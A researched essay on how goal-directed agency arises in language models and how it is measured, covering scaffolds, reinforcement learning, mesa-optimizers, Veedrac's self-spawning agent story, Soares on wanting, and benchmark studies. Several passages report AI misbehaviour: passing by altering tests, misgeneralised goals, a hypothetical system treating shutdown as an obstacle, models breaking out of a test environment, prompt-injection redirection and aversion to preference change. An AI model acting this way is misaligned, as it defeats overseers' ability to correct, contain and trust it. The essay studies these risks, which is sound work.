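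### Constantin's missing ingredients

In 2023, the mathematician and writer Sarah Constantin argued that language models still lacked what agency requires. An agent has to reason about the consequences of its actions, which takes a model of the world and a grasp of cause and effect. Its goals also have to survive changes in its concepts. If a company tells a machine to keep its customer list accurate, then replaces the list with a system that stores accounts, households and devices, the machine has to work out what its old goal means now. Constantin's related example was a chess engine that has learned one way of representing the board and generally can't use its knowledge with another.

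Constantin concluded that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals coherently and persistently, and expected the problem to take more than ten years to solve. The advance would have to come from the few researchers working on deep theoretical questions, because the thousands of engineers improving neural networks had no reason to look for it.

Readers objected that systems could learn cause and effect by practising in video games, where their actions have consequences and data are easy to collect. The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models can learn a good deal about how to investigate causes even from text. Constantin's larger prediction, that incremental engineering would not produce AI agents, has also done badly. By late 2026 the leading agents, which came from that kind of engineering, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or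 more. Their developers did not first solve the problem of changing concepts or add a module for causal reasoning. Constantin may still be right that a goal could go astray if a machine revised its whole picture of the world, since a day of programming rarely requires such a revision.

### One turn of the loop

The most visible way to make an agent out of a language model is to put a scaffold around it. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the model by itself as stateless: it turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards. An agent places that model in a lasting loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. The whole loop can be as short as this:

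```
record = goal + list of available commands
repeat up to 200 times:
    output = model(record)
    if output is "finished": stop
    result = run(output)
    record = record + output + result
```

Suppose the goal is to repair a program that adds up invoices. One turn of the loop then goes like this:

1. **Observation.** The scaffold sends the model the record so far. It contains the goal, the commands the model may use, and the result of the last command, a test that expected a total of 12 and got 11.
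2. **Model output.** The model writes that the program may be skipping the last invoice, and names a command that displays the relevant file.
3. **Action.** The scaffold picks the command out of the text and runs it on a real computer.
4. **New observation.** The scaffold adds the contents of the file to the record, and the next turn begins.

Some turns later, the model outputs a command that changes the file, then one that runs the test again. If the test still fails, the failure goes into the record and the model tries something else.

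This loop represents goals only as text. The scaffold has no concept of an invoice and can't distinguish good commands from bad ones. The model chooses every action, but the network doesn't change between turns, and its only memory of earlier turns is the record. Yet the combination passes the test proposed by Kenton and colleagues, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. For example, if someone made the usual command for displaying a file delete it instead, and the record mentioned the change, a competent model would use another command.

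Loops like this are much older than language models. Foster gives the example of Kubernetes, widely used software for managing groups of servers. Kubernetes compares the state of the servers with the state the operator asked for, and if they differ, it takes corrective steps that a programmer chose in advance. A language-model agent, by contrast, works out a course of action after it receives the goal, for tools and situations that nobody modelled beforehand. Both have a loop, so the loop can't be what separates them. The loop lets a system act, but how much agency the system has depends on what is inside the loop.

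Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires an agent to have five elements, organised so that they direct behaviour over time: perception, commitments, a sense of what matters at the moment, limits on what the system may do, and feedback. A system that lacks any of them isn't an agent on this account, however capable it is. Ferreira also warns against treating agency as a list of parts. A system can have a model, memory, tools and a planner and still not be much of an agent, for example if its memory stores facts without indicating when they matter.

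The loop above contains at least a crude version of all five. The result of each command supplies perception and feedback, the goal is a commitment, the list of commands sets limits, and the model judges what matters. But the loop can't decide whether to start. Ferreira calls this the activation problem, and illustrates it with a personal assistant that notices three things at once: a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of messages about a school event, and a sign that its user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, unless the messages turn out to say that a child is hurt. Most present agents don't have to make this decision, because a request, a schedule or some other event starts them. A timer can start a loop every morning without judging whether that morning is a good time to act.

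A very simple scaffold can produce a useful agent. In 2025 a team from Princeton and Stanford released mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of code and uses only a computer's command line as a tool. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, it fixed about 65 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real faults in open-source software. Auto-GPT, a more elaborate scaffold that thousands of people tried with OpenAI's GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, often repeated itself or lost track of its task. The newer agent was much better despite its simpler scaffold, so most of the improvement must have come from the model. Part of that improvement was greater general intelligence, but developers had also begun to train models for this kind of work.

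### What practice on long tasks strengthens

When the practice problems are long jobs on a computer instead of mathematics, reinforcement learning teaches a model which actions tend to succeed, and not just which lines of reasoning. The model runs inside a loop like the one above, perhaps for hundreds of turns, and the whole attempt scores 1 if the repaired software passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest form of the training rule is

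$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

θ (theta) stands for the network's settings and Δθ for the change to them. R is the score of the attempt, and b is the average score of several attempts at the same task. a is the model's action on turn t, and h is the record it had seen by then. The expression after the sum sign is the direction to adjust the settings to make that action more likely, and α (alpha) sets the size of the adjustment. The rule makes every action in an attempt more likely if the attempt scores better than average and less likely if it scores worse.

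Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed, so the average is 0.25. Each success then has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If the model reread the error message in four of the attempts, including both successes, the total push towards rereading is 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1. The other four attempts all failed, so the total push towards continuing without rereading is 4 × −0.25 = −1. After thousands of such tasks, the model routinely rereads error messages.

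Training can teach a model to handle error messages and persist without anyone writing rules for either. An attempt that gives up after the first obstacle scores 0, so training makes the model less likely to give up where continuing would have worked. For the same reason, it makes the model more likely to plan, check its work and try another approach when one fails. These habits are a large part of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

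The rule strengthens whatever came before a high score, including things the developers didn't want. If some attempts pass by altering the tests instead of repairing the software, the rule strengthens those too. Even a system that never cheats may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a video game called CoinRun, in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. In training, learning to go right had earned the same score as learning to reach the coin.

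Developers can influence how far ahead a system's learned goals extend. In a six-month project, for example, a person could rate how sensible each hour of work seems for the project instead of scoring the final result. Training would then favour actions that look good to the rater, rather than whatever actions would bring about the result six months later. The system might still complete the project, much as an employee who only cares about pleasing the manager can contribute to a plan the manager cares about. But it would probably miss strategies whose value the rater couldn't see, so this control may reduce performance.

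Reinforcement learning is deliberate, and on long tasks it is expensive. Developers choose the tasks, the tools and the score, but they don't have to understand how goal pursuit works or decide where in the network it should go. Jebari and Lundborg would rightly call the score an outside influence. It pushes the system towards success at the task, and goal pursuit develops because it helps.

### Learning from people who want things

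Pretraining doesn't score a model on success in the world, but the model can still learn goal pursuit from the people who wrote the text. For example, a programmer trying to fix a printer might write in an online discussion that reinstalling the driver didn't work, and then that another cable didn't work either. To predict the next message well, a model needs to keep track of what the programmer wants and what has already failed, because the programmer is unlikely to reinstall the driver again for no reason.

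If a prompt resembles the start of a discussion about fixing a printer, the most likely continuation is a sensible next step towards that goal, and a model can predict this step without wanting a working printer. A scaffold connected to the model turns the prediction into an action. This is why running a model in a loop could produce some goal-directed behaviour even when the model had little training beyond prediction. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside programmers, somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself.

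Pretraining teaches a language model how people pursue goals, which is most of the skill that agency requires, but it doesn't commit the model to any particular goal. The model imitates whichever kind of writer the prompt suggests, so it will continue an argument for a dam as readily as an argument against it. Some people go further and argue that language models have always been agents. They compare pretraining to behavioural cloning, a long-standing way to train robots in which a network learns to predict what a skilled operator would do and then does it. On this view, a language model is a clone of millions of human agents. That goes too far, because a clone of a driver can drive only if its outputs control the car.

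Imitation alone has a known weakness on long tasks. Skilled people rarely make the mistakes a clumsy imitator makes, so their examples show little about how to recover from them. One mistake takes the imitator into unfamiliar circumstances, where it makes more. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected damage from an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of a task's length in the worst case, so a task ten times as long could lead to up to a hundred times as much damage. Practice helps because the system makes its own mistakes and learns how to recover from them. This probably explains some of the difference between the loops of 2023 and those of 2025.

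### Search that nobody wrote

AlphaZero's designers hand-coded its search through possible moves. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked whether training could produce such a search inside a network without anyone specifying it. They called a network that does this kind of search a mesa-optimizer. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of the network for ones that score well. If the network it finds also searches through possible plans and picks the best by some standard of its own, one optimizer has produced another. Evolution similarly produced people who make plans.

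Most things produced by optimization aren't optimizers. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to appear when tasks are varied and a network has limited capacity. For example, there are 2²⁰ possible mazes, a little over a million, with 20 junctions where the way forward is either left or right. A network could memorize a route for each, but a method for finding routes takes far less space and also works on new mazes.

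There was little direct evidence for this in 2019. Researchers have since found several networks that look ahead:

- Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which a bad push can make the level impossible. The network had no planning component, but it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found plans for future moves inside a network of this kind, and changed its behaviour by altering them.
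- Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in 2024. They took only the network that suggests moves, without the search that people wrote around it. In positions with one clear best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy.
- Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku finished a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model had "rabbit" in mind as a possible ending before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

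These results show that ordinary training can produce planning in networks with no part built for it. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the hypothesis, that a learned search might serve a goal different from the one in training. The chess network looks ahead for good chess moves, and the language model looked ahead for a rhyme. CoinRun does show a system with the wrong goal, but running right is a simple habit that can be explained without a search through plans. Evidence of learned search and evidence of unintended goals therefore come mostly from different systems. Looking ahead for a rhyme also isn't agency in the sense of acting on the world, though the same ability would be useful to a system that did act.

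### An answer that starts an agent

A system could also produce an agent without being one. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) describes a fictional text predictor with every limitation a cautious developer might want. It has no wants, no memory and no access to the date, and it can't do more thinking than a person could in about ten seconds. When its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it replies with a short program.

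The program prompts the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips. For each idea, it prompts the model for code to carry it out, then runs the code. The program is a small agent, with a goal and a way of acting on it. To suggest this program, the model only had to recognise that language models can write code and that a helpful expert would know this. The command the model gives for calling itself is plausible but made up.

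In the story, the owner reads the program but doesn't run it. Veedrac imagines what might have happened if the owner had. The program might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, one copy of the model detects that the effort is badly coordinated and writes code to improve it, other copies build on that, and a swarm of programs grows into something much more capable than the model they all query. The intelligent part of the system would still have no goals; as Veedrac writes, "the agent doesn't have to be the smart piece of the system."

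Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could recommend calling another model. Veedrac thinks the danger lies in very good answers themselves, and that agents are the most powerful means such answers will tend to recommend. Asking how people succeeded in raising a million pounds selects for fraud. Similarly, asking for a better way to do something selects for methods that work, and using an agent is often one of them.

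Some parts of this argument deserve more confidence than others. It is now ordinary for a model to suggest building an agent. Somebody who asks how to track prices on a hundred websites may well get a program that calls a language model in a loop. But many steps would have to go right for a crude script to grow into a well-organised swarm, and the story makes this imaginable without showing that it's likely. One critic complained that Veedrac had begun with a strong intuition and built elaborate explanations around it.

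A person also has to run the program, so this route depends on a human decision. That decision protects people only if they read what they run. If a scaffold executes the model's outputs, nobody separately decides whether to run the program, and a model meant to do one small task can start other agents as a step towards completing it.

### Does finishing long jobs mean wanting things?

All of these routes matter more if long tasks require goal pursuit. Soares (2023) made that claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, responding to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares argued that the models of the time were also bad at large engineering projects and at writing long series of novels, and that this was more or less the same fact as their apparent lack of wants.

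Soares uses "wanting" to describe behaviour that an observer can see. A system wants an outcome in this behaviourist sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

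The argument is that obstacles keep disrupting long plans. A system that turns to something new whenever it meets an obstacle won't reach a distant target, so any system that does must keep returning to it. For example, suppose a system has a 95 per cent chance of getting each step of a 100-step job right. If any error is fatal, it finishes the job 0.6 per cent of the time. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, it finishes about 61 per cent of the time, even though it makes errors at the same rate.

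*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some early supporting measurements from simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Models' scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 (out of a maximum of 1) with their scores on SWE-bench. But more capable models tend to do better on almost every test, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability caused the higher SWE-bench scores.

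Soares adds that a system needn't want what it was trained for. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people want good food and the company of friends, and they invented birth control. A machine that had become very good at removing obstacles might likewise pursue a goal its developers never chose, and might treat their attempts to switch it off as another obstacle.

Commenters on the post disputed the inference from performing well to wanting something. A system that is good at answering "which action would get the most X?" might be just as good at answering the same question about Y. If a new prompt can redirect it, it doesn't want X in the way that worries people, who fear goals they can't see or change. Calling the whole arrangement a system that wants X doesn't imply that it will resist correction.

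Defenders of Soares replied that nobody can get a complete plan for a long project in advance. Thirty experiments with two possible results each can turn out in over a billion ways, and a plan would need a branch for every one. They argued that the practical solution is to keep a reasoner running that responds to results as they come in, and that this reasoner is what people should worry about. The critics answered that someone can ask the system again after each result, and that asking thirty times doesn't give it a lasting interest in the outcome any more than asking once does.

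One commenter expressed the disagreement as a forecast, giving a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that readers in a blind comparison preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, the commenter saw an 85 per cent chance that a system "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it, for a combined probability of about 60 per cent. The commenter also expected most agency in the real world to come from scaffolds that prompt the language model to plan, criticise and try again, and not from the model itself.

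The forecast's date has passed, but its most important part can't be scored. A blind contest can settle whether the novels are good enough, but the commenter admitted to not knowing how to define "tool-like" in terms Soares would accept. Another reader replied that this definition was almost the whole disagreement. A novel is also a poor test of Soares's claim, because nothing in a manuscript works against the writer's plan. The writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then add the foreshadowing.

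The agents of late 2026 are a better test. Ferreira describes systems that call tools, revise their plans, check their progress and keep going until they judge the task complete. Soares predicted that this behaviour would accompany success on long tasks, and it did. The commenter's expectation about scaffolds looks wrong, since scaffolds have become simpler while reinforcement learning has moved much of the persistence into the models. Some of the obstacles that agents have overcome were deliberate restrictions, as when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment.

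The evidence on lasting goals favours the commenter. Most of these agents start when somebody gives them a task and stop when they consider it done, and the same model will pursue a different target if given a different instruction. Foster lists among their recurring failures that hostile text, such as instructions on a web page, can redirect them. They are persistent, but they aren't firmly attached to their goals. Soares was therefore right that long tasks require a system to keep pursuing a target, but so far they haven't required it to have the same target from one task to the next.

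### How much somebody has to build

The routes differ in what people have to make on purpose, and in few of them does anyone have to design the goal pursuit itself:

| Route | What somebody deliberately provides | Where the goal pursuit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | A loop, a goal in words and some tools | The model's choice of actions |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, a place to act and a score | Habits that preceded high scores |
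| Imitation | Text by people and training to predict it | The people who wrote the text |
| Learned search | A network and varied tasks | A method that training happened to find |
| An answer that starts an agent | A question, and permission to run the answer | The program in the answer |

In every case, somebody or something has to connect the model's outputs to the world. Only the scaffold is an explicit mechanism for acting, and it can be as short as six lines of code. Imitation and learned search give a model skills that an agent uses, but they don't connect its outputs to anything. Veedrac's route also ends in a scaffold, but one that the model writes.

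The claim that agency doesn't arise automatically is therefore true in a limited sense. Good predictions don't turn into actions by themselves, and reliable work on long tasks has so far taken a great deal of expensive training. But when developers train a system to do long tasks well, it learns to pursue goals as part of that competence, without the theory of agency or specially designed module for wanting things that Constantin expected to be necessary.

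A developer who wants intelligence without agency can easily remove the loop, but this does little if the model has already practised on long tasks, because anyone with access to the model can add the six-line loop back. Leaving out the practice as well would make a more lasting difference, since the next person would then have to supply the training too.

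## Do intelligence and agency rise together in language models?

Newer language models do better on exams than older ones and complete longer jobs without help. This is consistent with intelligence and agency rising together, but models could also complete longer jobs only because they are more able, without putting more of their ability into reaching the goal. To find out which is happening, researchers need to measure goal-directedness separately from ability.

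### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can credit a system with goals if doing so helps us predict what it will do. It compares two predictions of the system's choices. One assumes that the system is pursuing a particular goal with some degree of success. The other is a blind guess that gives every option the same probability. The system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming the goal improves on the blind guess:

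$$\mathrm{MEG}_{U}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{me}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{me}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". Here π is the rule the system actually uses to choose, and U represents the goal by giving each outcome a number. The sum runs over the system's decisions, D. Pa is the information available at each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. π^me is a hypothetical agent that pursues the goal. There is one such agent for each level of success, and each behaves as randomly as it can while still reaching its level, so predicting the system this way requires no assumptions beyond its goal and how well it does. The formula uses the agent that best predicts the system's decisions, and E averages over what the system actually does.

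Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives an 80 per cent chance that the mouse goes towards the cheese. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a blind guess between left and right scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese.

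| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because it avoids the cheese more often than it would by chance. The maximum score depends on the task, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable. Ten choices like this one, for example, would allow a score of up to 6.9.

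A system scores zero on goal-directedness for any goal it can't affect. A weather forecaster, however good, scores zero for rain if its forecasts don't change the weather. It could still score highly if the goal were accurate forecasts, so any score has to be for a specific goal.

This measure doesn't fully separate goal-directedness from ability. If an investigator sees only where the cheese is and where the mouse goes, a mouse that always follows its poor sense of smell can get the same score as one that has a perfect sense of smell but often wanders off.

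### Do models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this problem by testing each model's abilities first. They then measured how much of that ability it used towards a goal in its instructions:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

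R_actual is the model's average result, and R_random is the result of choosing at random. R_able is the result the model would get if it made full use of the abilities it has shown. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, even if its result is poor.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, choosing from up to five. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. Averaging four measurements halves the error. A separate test shows how accurately the model can estimate the height of one block when that is its only task.

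Two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres. Suppose a model was accurate enough in the separate test to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average 16.5. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The final task combined all of this with measuring. In March and April 2025, the team tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

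Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 11.32 centimetres for one of them, more than any block's true height. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the measure seems to capture something fairly stable about each model.

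This is some of the most direct evidence on whether intelligence and agency rise together. The models' skills at the separate parts of the task were not strongly related to their goal-directedness, so more capable models didn't reliably use more of their ability. But the evidence comes from only eight models, which were much weaker than today's agents, and only from tasks with toy blocks.

The test measures only pursuit of the goal in the instructions, so a model that stops measuring early might still be pursuing a goal it learned in training, such as finishing quickly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success can also mislead, since a system with the wrong goal may still do its task well if that serves its goal.

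### A general factor, and a smaller one

Most of the evidence that intelligence and agency rise together comes from ordinary benchmarks, which don't measure ability separately from its use. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was almost as high for pairs from different categories (0.68) as for pairs from the same category (0.79).

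The spread of release dates inflates these figures. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. If every model released in 2026 beats every model from 2023 at both chemistry and booking flights, the two skills will correlate strongly across the group, even if they are unrelated among models released in the same month.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive. GPQA Diamond, an exam of graduate-level science questions, had a weight of 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software bugs, had a weight of 0.23. Models that do well on exams therefore tend to do well at fixing bugs.

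Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe the correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities a person has. A strong general factor shows that scores vary together, but not why.

Epoch AI also found a second component, which separates work on a computer from some other skills:

| Higher scores on these raise the second component | Weight | Higher scores on these lower it | Weight |
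|---|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company (office work) | 0.42 | VideoMME (questions about videos) | −0.35 |
| OSUniverse (using a computer) | 0.37 | VPCT (physics in pictures) | −0.28 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 0.35 | FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | −0.26 |
| Factorio Learning Environment (running a factory in a game) | 0.33 | | |

The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This suggests that companies can improve agentic skills without improving other skills as much.

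The evidence for this is fairly weak. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from similar models. The method also forces the second component to be uncorrelated with the first, so their lack of correlation isn't a discovery about agency. Nor does a low score on the second component mean a model is passive. GPT-5 had one of the five lowest scores, although it could do programming tasks that take people hours.

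### Longer jobs and better marks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also done. It then estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has a set chance of completing, usually 50 per cent. The table compares some of METR's figures, reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), with GPQA Diamond results from Epoch AI. The two sources cover different models, so the table matches their results only by year.

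| Year | Length of task a model could do | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 minutes (GPT-4) | 35% (Claude 2) |
| 2024 | 40 minutes (o1) | 60% (o1-mini) |
| 2025 | 3 hours (GPT-5) | 87% (Grok 4) |

Exam scores and task length both rose quickly, but exam scores then neared their maximum. The best score in 2025 was 93 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for human experts, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. Task length has no maximum, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles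 roughly every 3.6 months.

A longer time horizon can reflect factors other than greater agency. A task may take people a week because it has many steps, because each step is hard, or because they first have to acquire background knowledge the model already has. The estimates are also uncertain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test.

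Agents do much worse at work than the time horizon would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent for those that involved writing code to run models for users.

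In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that the length of real task an agent can handle is growing more slowly than benchmarks predict. The Remote Labor Index tests models on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best result rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. On all of these measures, models are improving at long jobs as they improve at exams, but their success at long jobs depends heavily on the kind of job.

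### Solving a problem and finding one

The difference can be large in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems whose answers a computer can check. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could use a search engine and run programs, solved 49 for less than three dollars each on average. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

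Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because solving them means applying known techniques to a new case. They say agents are worse at the earlier stages of research. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is still interesting, but in the researchers' experience, agents don't change direction well. When asked for new problems, agents focus on details that people find dull. These are impressions from working with the agents, not measurements.

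Agents have done much worse at open-ended research, where it is often unclear at first whether an idea has worked, and researchers may have to backtrack. Many earlier tests of agents on AI research used only narrow tasks with easily checked results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more open-ended test, in which researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days to work, and plenty of money for computing. The people who wrote those papers then reviewed the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6.

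Weak agency can't explain the whole contrast with physics, because the physics problems required agency too. Astra had to find papers, write programs, check the results and keep going until it had an answer, though it didn't have to decide which answer was worth finding.

Some of the research failures do look like a lack of goal-directedness in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget unspent. When they reviewed their own drafts, they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but they mostly added caveats instead of fixing them. They didn't make good use of helpful information they already had, like a model that notes it should measure a block again and then doesn't.

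Poor judgement explains other failures. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. METR's update provides better evidence that judgement is a separate problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument doesn't require a long plan or much persistence, so weak agency is unlikely to explain this result. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful.

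The comparison with physics also doesn't control for difficulty. A day's calculation by a known method is easier than months of original research, for people as well as machines. A fairer comparison would use a well-posed problem and an open-ended one that take the same experts the same amount of time.

Training may explain why judgement lags. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and a choice of research topic is much harder to score. If so, part of the gap reflects which skills companies know how to train rather than a general difference between intelligence and agency. Strong benchmark results also don't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two with the highest general capability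 scores.

### Do more capable models have more consistent preferences?

Agency also involves pursuing a goal consistently, and some evidence suggests that preferences become more consistent as models become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't be mistaken for a preference.

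They then gave each outcome x an average value μ (mu) and a spread σ (sigma), and calculated the probability that the model would prefer it to another outcome, y:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ (phi) turns the result into a probability. If one outcome is worth 1 more than another and the combined spread is also 1, the model should choose it about 84 per cent of the time. The better these values predict the model's choices, the closer the model is to having a single ranking of all the outcomes.

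The fit was better in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of sets of three options, but the largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time.

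Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. In a later online discussion, Mazeika said that the implied values of different lives become much closer to equal when models reason before they answer. More capable models were also more averse to having their strong preferences reversed in the future, although the researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

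A consistent ranking of outcomes is weaker evidence of agency than it seems, because a system that only predicted how much an average person would like each outcome would also produce one. A better predictor would produce a more consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings of more capable models also resemble one another, and suggest that this is because the models learn from much the same text. This resemblance would fit a predictor of human opinion at least as well as a system with its own values.

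A person who prefers one outcome to another will usually work harder for it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether language models do the same. It first repeated the paired choices with seven newer models and found very consistent preferences. The values it calculated from some of the choices predicted, on average, 94 per cent of the others. But the outcomes that the models preferred didn't work as incentives. If that result holds more widely, the preferences in *Utility Engineering* describe what models choose when asked, not goals that motivate their work.

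### The "hot mess" theory

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that greater intelligence makes a system's behaviour less coherent. If so, a machine that goes wrong is more likely to do a confusing mix of things than to pursue one bad goal. He tested this "hot mess" theory with a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

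The survey measured impressions, which could be misleading. A famous scientist does more kinds of things than an ant and leaves a better record of them, so people have more chances to notice contradictions. An ant may seem coherent mainly because people know so little about what it does.

Sohl-Dickstein's later work with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), *The Hot Mess of AI*, measures models' behaviour directly. It gives a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divides its errors into a systematic part and a random part:

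$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

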